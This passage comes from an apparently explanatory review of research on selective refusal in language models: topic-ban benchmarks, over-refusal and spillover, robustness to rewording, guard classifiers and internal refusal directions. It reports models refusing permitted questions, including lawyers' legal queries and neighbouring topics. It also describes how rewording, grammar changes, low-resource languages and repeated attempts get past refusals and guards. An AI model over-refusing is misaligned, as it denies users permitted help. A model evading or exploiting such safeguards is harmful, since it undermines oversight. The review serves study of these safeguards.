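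SELECT, the benchmark that supplied the river example, avoids this problem by banning subjects that chatbots normally discuss freely.

### Drawing the edge with a database

Vasisht and colleagues took their subjects from YAGO, a knowledge graph (a database of how things are related). It records, for example, that the Nile is a river and that a river is a body of water. The team started from five broad headings (people, places, organizations, products and creative works), followed such links down as far as six levels, and kept 394 subjects. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each subject, and the team reserved 30 per subject for testing, 11,820 in all.

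The links in the graph determine whether the model should refuse or answer each question. A model banned from discussing rivers should also refuse questions about subjects below rivers in the graph, such as the Nile (generalization), but answer questions about subjects beside rivers, such as oceans, or above them, such as bodies of water (specificity). The specificity measure is slightly harsh because a question about bodies of water may be partly about rivers.

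The team tested five techniques on six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Two techniques changed only the prompt. One gave a plain instruction to decline the subject, and the other combined an instruction with six worked examples and a request to reason first. The remaining three were activation steering, supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning followed by preference training. These need access to a model's internals, so the team used them only on the four open models. A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and its results matched human labels 93.8% of the time.

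| Technique | Abstention rate | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 25–98% | 6–88% | 49–98% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 76–100% | 41–98% | 23–95% |
| Activation steering | 80–98% | 53–69% | 79–91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82–90% | 76–85% | 59–78% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 49–74% | 30–67% | 76–90% |

In 16 of the 24 combinations of technique and model, the model refused more than 80% of questions on the banned topic. The techniques were less reliable on subtopics, where refusal rates fell by an average of 21 to 26 percentage points with prompting and steering, but by only 7 with supervised fine-tuning.

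Models sometimes fail to refuse a subtopic because they don't know it belongs to the refused topic, but this explains only some of the failures. Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each subtopic belonged to its parent subject, for example whether the Nile is a river. For most models and techniques, wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the failures. In most cases, the model could correctly say that the subtopic belonged to the refused topic but still answered questions about it.

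The failures were also hard to predict. A subject that was difficult to ban with one technique was often easy to ban with another, and a subject's frequency in a large collection of training text was a poor predictor of how well a ban would work. A developer would therefore have to test each ban separately.

### Whether fine-tuning really generalizes best

Fine-tuning covered subtopics best, but it also used the most examples about them. Each fine-tuned model learned to decline 40 questions, half of them about subtopics, so a model banned from discussing rivers had trained on questions about particular rivers. SELECT includes at most five named rivers, so 20 questions could easily cover them all. Steering used 20 questions on the banned subject, only five of them about subtopics, and the plain instruction included no examples. The fine-tuned models had not seen the test questions, but they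 may have trained on many of the same subtopics.

Fine-tuning may still generalize better than the other techniques. A broad subject such as "people" has far more subtopics than 20 questions can cover, yet the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 refused questions about distant subtopics at least as often as questions about close ones. With prompting and steering, refusals were 20 to 60% lower for subtopics five levels below the subject than for subtopics one level below it. A fairer test would be to train a model only on questions about rivers in general and then ask it about the Nile.

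The fine-tuned models covered the banned subject well, but on average they wrongly refused 31% of questions about permitted neighboring subjects, compared with 14% for the steered models. The choice of examples may explain part of this difference too. A quarter of the off-topic questions used for steering were about close neighbors of the banned subject. For fine-tuning, the ordinary answers came from anywhere outside the banned part of the graph, so a model might have seen few questions about neighboring subjects such as oceans.

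Vasisht and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning offered the best trade-off, because its generalization and specificity were only 10 points apart on average. But a small gap only means that the two kinds of error were about equally common. A model that scored 50% on both would have no gap. Fine-tuning, steering and prompting with worked examples all average about 74% across the two scores. Fine-tuning made the model refuse more requests both inside and outside the topic, but by this measure it did not make the model better at telling them apart.

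The choice of model may matter more than the technique. GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt had the best result in the study. It declined 99.7% of questions on the banned subject and 79.6% of those on its subtopics, and answered 94.6% of the permitted ones. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. With the same kind of prompt, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, declined nearly all questions, including 77% of those it should have answered.

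### Bans on combined subjects

Most real policies are narrower than a ban on a whole subject. A rule against advice on making a virus more dangerous combines a subject with something a person might do with it. SELECT includes 156 combinations of harmless subjects, such as drinking alcohol in parks or the damage that nylon production does to rivers. A model trained to refuse questions about bodies of water in England should decline questions about rivers in London but answer questions about rivers in Egypt and about England in general.

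Models declined banned combinations of subjects nearly as often as banned single subjects, but they were much worse at answering related questions that weren't banned. Average specificity, the share of these related questions that the models answered, fell from 69% to 48% with fine-tuning and from 86% to 64% with steering. The fine-tuned models declined questions on subtopics more often than questions on the banned combination itself, which suggests that they had learned to decline anything that resembled part of the combination.

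Models had a milder version of the same problem when a single subject was banned. They declined questions about neighboring subjects more often when the banned subject was further down the graph. A narrower rule therefore doesn't necessarily produce narrower refusals, because a narrow subject shares more vocabulary and content with the subjects around it. Vasisht and colleagues give the example of a ban on terrorism that leads a model to refuse questions about Islam as well.

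### The same trade-off in newer models

SELECT's newest models date from 2024. Later experiments on newer models used different tests but found a similar trade-off. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers tried to make Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, decline questions about world politics. It already declined 25% of them. The researchers could raise this to nearly 50% with little effect on other questions, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they pushed for 100%, the model also declined most general questions.

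In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B a narrower rule, which was to decline requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same elections. Training on refusals raised the share of forbidden requests it declined from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised false refusals from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words or topics. XSTest isn't about politics, so the model had learned something much broader than the rule.

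In a separate run, which had started with fewer false refusals, they then added about 5,000 borderline questions with ordinary answers. They made each question by rewriting a forbidden request into a harmless one on the same topic.

| | Without borderline examples | With borderline examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests declined | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Harmless counterparts declined | 32.9% | 4.2% |

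The borderline examples removed most of the false refusals near the edge but also lowered coverage by about four points. This supports the argument that better examples can correct an overly broad ban. However, the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the improvement might be smaller on questions that people write.

In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless answers written by a different model with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. A likely reason is that a model changes less when trained on its own answers.

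### Listing what is allowed

Some developers have the opposite problem, because they want a model to refuse everything outside one topic. A shop's chatbot, for example, should help customers find products and decline all other requests, which nobody can list in full. It should therefore decline nearly all possible questions, whereas safety training usually bans a small part of them.

The two kinds of rule also call for different responses to unfamiliar questions. If a question is unlike anything in its training, a model banned from discussing rivers should answer, while a model permitted to discuss only shopping should decline. A technique that spreads refusals widely is therefore bad for a ban, but may suit a rule that permits only one topic.

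Yunis and colleagues studied the second kind of rule in Mistral, Llama and IBM Granite models. They found that supervised fine-tuning needs more varied forbidden prompts than circuit breaking does. In one experiment on Mistral 7B, they permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and writing stories, and trained the model to decline math and program execution. They also tested it on kinds of request in neither set, such as general question answering.

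| Technique | Forbidden tasks from training declined | Other forbidden tasks declined | Permitted tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Preference training | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Probe on the model's activity | 100% | 91% | 19% |

After fine-tuning, the model almost perfectly distinguished permitted tasks from forbidden ones among those it had seen in training, but it declined only 28% of the unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers swapped the permitted and forbidden tasks, it declined 52% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 96% for circuit breaking. The swap increased the forbidden set from two kinds of task to six, so the improvement fits the finding that fine-tuning needs a variety of forbidden tasks. However, the swap also changed the permitted tasks, which may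 also have affected the result.

These results don't show that circuit breaking would be the best way to ban rivers as a topic. A shop's chatbot benefits if training on two kinds of forbidden task makes it decline most others, but a general assistant would be useless if training on a few questions about rivers made it decline most other questions. If the training examples cover the subject well, a developer with a short list of banned subjects would probably prefer fine-tuning, because the model still tends to answer unfamiliar questions.

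A developer can also set a permitted purpose in the system prompt, without any training. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 imaginary assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments, by asking them exam questions that were plainly off topic as well as permitted questions. Qwen3 235B declined 99% of the off-topic questions and accepted 99% of the permitted ones. Llama 3.3 70B also accepted nearly all permitted questions, but declined only 70% of the off-topic ones. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model declined almost every off-topic question, but also more than a quarter of the permitted ones. The best models can therefore follow a simple boundary from instructions alone, at least when the forbidden questions are far from it.

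### What happens when every example is a refusal

Few developers would train a model only on refusals, but the results of doing so show why ordinary answers matter in the training data. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) fine-tuned six Llama and Gemma models without ordinary answers, using about 700 refusals in one of five categories: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions or sexual content. This was one baseline for their method of editing a small part of a model's weights.

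The resulting models declined 93 to 100% of harmful requests. They also declined 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and category. Every version of Llama 3.1 8B declined at least 92% of harmless requests. These models would have scored very well on a test that used only harmful requests.

The researchers' own method also trained only on harmful requests, but it avoided most of this damage. They located the parts of the model most involved in refusing, then trained two copies in which only those parts could change, one to refuse and one to comply. They added the difference between the copies to the original model. Changes common to both copies cancel out, which may be why the model did not learn to refuse everything. The edited models refused 0.6 to 12.8% of harmless requests. They refused over 90% of harmful requests in the best cases, but only 14% in the worst case, health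 advice.

These harmless requests were general instructions, so the low false-refusal rates show that the edited models still worked as assistants. They are weaker evidence about whether a ban on legal opinions would also block a question about how courts work. Kasliwal and colleagues found that their method did worst on health and law, where the original models barely distinguished between what the policy allowed and what it forbade.

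The wording of the refusals used in training can also make a model refuse questions outside the topic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on responses that gave only the reasons for declining produced fewer false refusals than models trained on responses that opened with a stock refusal. Replacing the stock opening with a neutral phrase that didn't mention safety didn't solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that a model can easily learn to produce a fixed opening from a few superficial cues, but has to use the content of the question to give a relevant reason.

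### Categories are not independent switches

Many policies list categories such as crime, health and legal advice as if a developer could turn refusals on or off separately for each one. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this by editing Llama 3.1 8B for one category at a time and measuring refusals in the others.

| Requests | Original model | Edited for crime | Edited for health |
|---|---|---|---|
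| Crime | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Hate speech and related | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| Health | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Legal and related | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual content and related | 68% | 98% | 95% |

The edit for crime raised refusals of health requests more than the edit for health did. The health test was very small, so the difference between 80% and 90% means little, but the effects of the edits clearly spread across categories. A cautious developer might want a model to decline all of these requests, so some would welcome the extra refusals, though a developer who wanted to block crime and allow legal advice would not.

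The likely cause is that refusals in different categories rely on many of the same model components. For each category, Kasliwal and colleagues selected the 20% of eligible components that contributed most to refusals. On average, any two categories shared about 73% of their selected components, compared with 20% expected by chance. According to Itai and colleagues' summary, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that different kinds of refusal had distinct patterns of activity, but steering with any of these patterns gave a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The proposed explanation is that all the kinds share a common core, with some parts specific to each.

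The overlap between two kinds of refusal need not be equal in both directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes detectors trained on models' internal activity. Across several model families, detectors trained on safety refusals recognized refusals due to missing knowledge better than detectors trained on missing-knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals.

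Removing refusals in one category can also affect refusals in others. A developer might have a good reason to remove them, such as letting a medical chatbot give medical advice. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in one category at a time in two small models and measured the effect on seven categories. Targeting cybersecurity in Mistral 7B reduced the refusal rate in that category from 67% to 6%. The rate in a category called safety also fell, from 94% to 64%, but most of the others changed little.

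Targeting safety weakened refusals much more. Refusals in that category fell to 37%, while cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10% and refusals of biased content from 97% to 40%. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. Before this training, the models' internal activity for safety overlapped broadly with their activity for the other categories, while their activity for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that for safety. Developers might therefore be able to use this overlap to predict some of the spillover, although two targeted categories are too few to establish a rule.

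Mushtaq and colleagues then added examples of proper refusals from the affected categories to the training data. In Mistral, this completely restored cybersecurity refusals, but refusals of biased content recovered only to 57%. So even a developer who expects the problem may not be able to fully correct it.

Developers can still control categories separately to a degree. Jain and colleagues used refusal tokens to raise refusals in two categories with few extra false refusals, and cybersecurity proved fairly separate from everything except safety. But a developer who changes a model's weights to adjust one category has to retest all the others, with questions the policy allows as well as those it forbids. A separate topic classifier has an advantage here because a developer can lower its threshold for one category without changing the model or the other thresholds.

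## Whether refusals survive rewording and changes of context

A model can refuse questions on every subtopic of a ban and still answer a banned question when it is reworded. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about rivers might decline "Which river runs through London?" but answer "What flows under Tower Bridge?", which has the same answer. Rewording can also make a model refuse a permitted question. The same model might explain why the sea is salty but refuse when someone asks why the sea doesn't taste like river water.

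Developers need to measure the two failures separately, because making a model more cautious can reduce the first and increase the second.

### Forbidden requests in other words

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests refusals on 44 topics that a developer might want a model to decline, from fraud to legal advice. It has ten requests on each topic, all phrased as commands, and rewrites each of these 440 requests in 20 ways, which adds 8,800 more. Some of the changes are ordinary, such as slang, misspellings or translation, while others imitate attempts to get around a refusal.

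The team tested 56 models on the original requests and eight of those models on the rewritten ones. A response counted as an answer if it gave substantial help with the request, even if it began with an apology.

| Change to the request | Change in the share answered, across eight models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
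| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| French | −1 to +8 |
| Chinese | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | −58 to +60 |

The range for the three Indian languages is wide for two reasons. Some of the weaker models could barely use these languages, so they gave useless replies, which counted as refusals. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma understood more, and the share of forbidden requests they answered was 20 to 60 percentage points higher than in English. They had apparently learned enough of the languages to help, but their refusal training, probably mostly in English, had not fully carried over. GPT-4o's rate in these languages stayed within four points of its English rate.

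Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. If a rewording makes a model answer 40 requests it used to decline and decline 40 it used to answer, the average stays the same. Some of the answers were also not failures, because the developer's own rules allowed them. For example, OpenAI's published policy allowed advice on adult topics, and GPT-4o mostly answered requests for it.

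The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work shows that the problem persists. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests and made seven versions of each by changing only the grammar. Each model replied to every version ten times, and a version counted as a failure if at least one reply was harmful. In the worst grammatical form for each model, the failure rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for the original commands. Larger models were not reliably safer. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger increase.

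Measuring failure by the worst grammatical form and the worst of ten replies overstates the problem for someone who asks once in ordinary language. Klerings and colleagues also found that one grammatical form dominated three public sets of training data. When they trained a model on more varied examples, its worst-case failure rate fell from 85% to 8%, with no loss of general ability.

A model can stop refusing a request without giving a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes tests that replaced single words in harmful requests to five Qwen3.5 models. The replacements removed about 20% of refusals in the 2-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 27-billion-parameter one, but the share of responses that a separate model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points. In many cases, the new word may have made the request less dangerous, or the model may have given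 a safe reply without refusing.

Researchers who deliberately set out to defeat refusals have often succeeded, so tests of ordinary rewording understate what a determined person could obtain.

A rewording can also change what the person is asking for. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then consistently answered 263 of them. Nearly all of those answers would be failures under a strict topic ban, but they could be correct under a policy based on how much an answer would help someone act. In that case, a test that treats the two requests as paraphrases would count good behavior as inconsistency.

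### Permitted questions that a rewording blocks

Tests of false refusals usually measure the share of harmless questions that a model declines. That share doesn't show whether the model declines the same questions consistently or reacts to small differences in wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection called ParaGuard to test this. They took 2,000 seed questions from three public sets of requests that look risky but are meant to be harmless, then generated five paraphrases of each. After automatic filtering, about 10,000 questions remained.

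Their measure starts with a refused question and finds the five most similar questions that the model answered. It then compares the refused question with each of the five:

score = 0.4·drift + 0.1·shift + 0.5·contrast

Drift is how much the model's vectors for the tokens differ, position by position. Shift is how much the model's probabilities for those tokens differ. Contrast is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how improbable each question as a whole is under the model. A refusal counts as seriously confused if its average score over the five comparisons is at least 0.75. The confusion rate is the share of refusals that reach this level.

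| Model | False refusals | Average score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

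Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of questions, but their confusion rates were 41% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in consistency.

The average scores of these two models differ by only 0.067, but the cutoff of 0.75 turns that gap into a hundredfold difference. The scores also may not be comparable between models, because they depend on each model's own vectors and probabilities. And the score doesn't directly count contradictions, because the five similar questions can come from anywhere in the collection and need not be paraphrases of the refused one. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase sets in which a model answered some versions and refused others.

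The paraphrases themselves are another weakness. ParaGuard accepts a paraphrase if its sentence vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the seed's, which is a loose requirement. "Why do dams hold?" and "Why do dams fail?" use nearly the same words but have opposite meanings, and a check of this kind could easily accept one as a paraphrase of the other. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. That figure doesn't apply directly to ParaGuard, which uses a different check, but it is a reason to doubt that all of ParaGuard's paraphrases keep the original meaning.

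ParaGuard's results hint at the same problem. Anonto and colleagues separated out 436 questions that shared much of the seed's wording but had drifted in meaning. Mistral 7B's confusion rate was highest on these questions, at 64%. Some of its refusals may have been sensible, since the questions really were different. However, the group contained only about 14 refusals, and the confusion rate for close, low-risk paraphrases was nearly as high, at 59%.

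ParaGuard also used keywords to identify refusals, and two models with some of the worst results, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, date from 2023. ParaGuard therefore supports the claim that a false-refusal rate can hide inconsistency, but it doesn't show how inconsistent current products are.

### When the user explains why

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that small language models refused more often when users stated their role, for example by writing "I am a defense lawyer" before asking about a violent crime. The models were of the kind that law offices run on their own computers to protect confidential files. Guides to using language models often recommend that people state their role and purpose, and one would expect this to reduce refusals because it gives an innocent reason for the question.

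One study tested four models on 1,000 harmless questions about subjects such as violence and illegal activity. The models received each question alone and again after a statement that the user was a lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. The table shows refusal rates without and with the supreme-court statement.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
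| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

Kucherenko and colleagues summarize the effect as a 2-fold to 20-fold increase in refusals, but most increases in the table are about threefold or less. In English, refusals rose by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, depending on the model and the role the user claimed. Refusals rose about 18-fold for Apertus in French, where the starting rate was very low. In Gemma and Apertus, both legal roles caused more refusals than a blunt demand to ignore the usual content restrictions.

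The team then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the supreme-court statement raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus also refused more often, mainly in French, but Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing either way. A law office could therefore avoid most of these refusals by choosing Gemma or Qwen.

Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the models are close to refusing these questions even without the legal role, and that adding it is enough to make them refuse some. The models may also have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to manipulate them. The team cites a 2026 cybersecurity study in which explicit authorization also increased refusals. If larger models behave the same way, a policy that depends on who is asking will need real identity checks, because users who truthfully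 state their role could be refused more often.

Earlier turns in a conversation can affect refusals as much as a stated purpose does. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 questions that each requested a negative opinion about some kind of real institution. When a neutral factual question about the same institutions came first, every model answered the opinion question less often, by 17.8 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. An earlier refusal in the conversation lowered the answer rate by as much as 23 points or raised it by as much as 36.5, depending on the model. A test that asks each question in a new conversation can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves partway through one.

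### Stock phrases in training

Stock refusals in the training data, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", seem to be one source of false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* found that training on only the reasons for refusing reduces false refusals, and it includes experiments that help to explain why.

The researchers trained models on 1,024 ordinary conversations and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the replies to the harmful requests were written. They then measured how often each model answered the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest, and how often it answered requests in two harmful sets. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

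| Replies used in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Fixed neutral phrase, then a reason | 44% | 2%, 4% |
| Varied refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2%, 2% |
| A reason, then a refusal at the end | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| A reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| A reason that names what the user asked for | 80% | 4%, 5% |

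The neutral phrase, "Thank you for asking!", left the model almost as prone to false refusals as the stock apology did. Removing the opening led the model to answer slightly more requests in one of the harmful sets.

The researchers also looked at which words most influenced how the model began its response. After training on reasons alone, a meaningful part of the question had the most influence for 78 of 79 harmless questions. After training with the stock refusal, this was true for only seven, and for 48 the most influential word was an alarming one.

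In another experiment, they attached the stock refusal only to training questions that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting a photograph, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. Its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed. The experiment is less convincing for "money". The share of harmless money questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal was attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to any of the other four words. The six-point difference is only three questions, because there were 50 test questions per word.

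This problem may be smaller in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical, and that two Llama 3.1 models also relied on a fixed sentence. Newer models gave more varied refusals and included reasons. Training on refusals of that kind worked better, but a finished model's varied refusals don't prove that its developer trained it on varied examples.

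### Classifiers react to wording too

Rewording also affects guard models, which are separate classifiers that judge whether text is safe. Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models by changing the wording of a chatbot's answers while keeping the meaning the same, as far as their automatic check could ensure. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the guard would label the second unsafe.

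An answer counted as unstable if at least one paraphrase moved its score across the cutoff. Fewer than 1% of answers that a guard had confidently labeled safe were unstable, compared with 36 to 75% of those confidently labeled unsafe, depending on the guard. Figures of exactly 50% and 75% suggest that some of the unsafe groups contained few answers. The percentages also rise with the number of paraphrases, since one is enough to make an answer unstable.

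Their remedy is to train the guard to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. For n paraphrases with scores p_i, training minimizes

L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

Here p̂ is a common target for the whole set, and L is the average distance from it. The method needs no human labels. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards became more consistent partly by calling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. They therefore based the target on how the scores were distributed. If most scores were low and a few were much higher, they set the target near the 25th percentile so that the few lenient scores couldn't pull the rest up. If a few were much lower than the rest, they used the 75th percentile. Otherwise they used a value slightly below the middle.

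This reduced label changes by 45 to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six guards. The benefit extended only partly to styles not used in training, such as legal language or pirate talk. For two of the three larger guards, paraphrases in those styles changed more of the "safe" labels after training than before.

Training for consistency can also teach a guard to ignore real differences. One of the listed paraphrases of "Don't let anyone in" was "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is less strict. Pinneri and Louizos reworded answers, not questions, and their guards look for toxic or harmful content, so the results apply only indirectly to a classifier that decides whether a question is about biology. They still suggest that developers should test any classifier on paraphrases. Anthropic already uses paraphrases when training its own classifiers.

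*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that a guard's verdict on whether an exchange is harmful can also change just because the response is worded like a refusal.

### What changes inside the model

Wording can affect a refusal even when the model's activity still reflects what the question is about. Researchers study this with refusal directions, the vectors that steering adds to make a model refuse. They commonly calculate one by subtracting the model's average activity on questions it should answer from its average activity on questions it should decline. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind could control refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but far from identical. Suppressing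 the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions.

Steering with any of these directions increases both wanted and unwanted refusals. Wording that shifts the model's representation of a question along one of these directions could therefore make the model refuse a harmless question, and wording that shifts it the opposite way could make the model answer a forbidden one.

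A model's judgment that a request is harmful appears to be partly separate from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined a model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that the chat software adds. Harmful requests grouped together at the end of the request even when the model went on to answer them, while requests at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

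Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had different effects. They followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which they take as evidence that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

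This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't fully show what the refusal direction does. "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but it is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might only have made the word "No" more likely. In a discussion of the work, the researchers accepted that the direction may act shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

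The grammar experiments fit this separation. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple detector on internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It was right about 70% of the time whether the requests used the original grammar or another form, even though the refusal rate changed a great deal. They then strengthened a pattern in Gemma 2 2B that was associated with one grammatical form. The model now refused every harmful request it had previously answered in the other forms, compared with 18% when they strengthened random patterns. It also refused about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had previously answered, all of which resembled harmful ones. Refusal in this model therefore depended on a combination of meaning and grammar.

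Restating a claim can stop a model from refusing it, even when the restatement fully endorses the claim. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 29.6% of 108 directly stated claims but 19.4% of the restated versions. Replacing part of the model's internal activity on the restated version with its activity on the direct version restored the refusal in 12 of 13 cases, all chosen because restating the claim had removed the refusal. The internal difference therefore mattered in those cases, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often it explains a missing refusal.

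If a model often represents harm correctly but fails to refuse, developers could try to connect the two more closely. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the harmfulness signal as a detector. On one set of persuasive harmful prompts, their detector caught 75% using the activity of a Qwen2 model, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%.

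*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) later found, however, that internal detectors had no advantage over the model's own refusals when both had the same false-alarm rate. Matching the rates makes the comparison fairer, because any detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall.

### Ten wordings of one question

Small failure rates matter more when people can try again. Suppose a model refuses each wording of a forbidden question with probability 0.95, and the refusals are independent. If a person tries ten wordings, the probability that the model refuses all of them is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the person has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

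Real wordings are not independent, because they ask about the same thing. If a model has never learned that the Thames is a river, it may answer many different questions about the Thames. If it has learned that well, it may refuse them all. The same average refusal rate can therefore lead to very different results over ten attempts:

| How refusals vary between questions | Average refusal rate | Chance of at least one answer in ten wordings |
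|---|---|---|
| The model refuses every wording of every question with probability 0.95 | 95% | 40% |
| For 90% of questions the probability is 0.99, and for the rest it is 0.59 | 95% | 19% |
| The model refuses every wording of 95% of questions and none of the rest | 95% | 5% |

Jordan's results suggest that refusals vary more between questions than they would if each attempt were independent. Jordan took about 4,500 cases in which one of six models had refused a question, excluding plainly harmful questions, and repeated each four times with the same wording. Only 9 to 144 questions per model got both clear refusals and clear answers. Most of the variation in how much an earlier turn mattered also came from real differences between questions rather than chance. Rewording would probably produce more mixed results than exact repeats, but these figures are a reason to expect less than the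 40% that independence would give.

The calculation can also be too optimistic because it assumes the ten wordings are typical, while someone who learns from each refusal can choose a next wording that is more likely to succeed. Developers should therefore test several wordings of each question and report both the average refusal rate and how often the model refuses every wording.

Adding a classifier may help less than its failure rate suggests. If a model and a classifier each miss 5% of forbidden requests, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% should get past both. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* cites Karne (2026), which found that guard models and internal detectors flagged the requests a model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it answered. Karne attributes this to openly harmful wording, which triggers both safeguards.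 A classifier is then more likely to miss the requests that the model fails to refuse, so a developer has to measure the combined failure rate directly.

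## Whether a model that declines still has the information

A model that declines every question about the Nile may still have everything it learned about the Nile. This matters most when anyone can download the weights and train the refusal away.

A refusal looks the same whether the information is missing or withheld. Researchers therefore use elicitation, which means prompting a model, training it further or reading its internal activity to find information the model contains but does not output.

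### What it means to lack a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine a world where it is 1949, and suppose that developers in both worlds train a model in the same way and then try to remove the fact. If they succeed completely, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

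I(U(θ), Y) = 0

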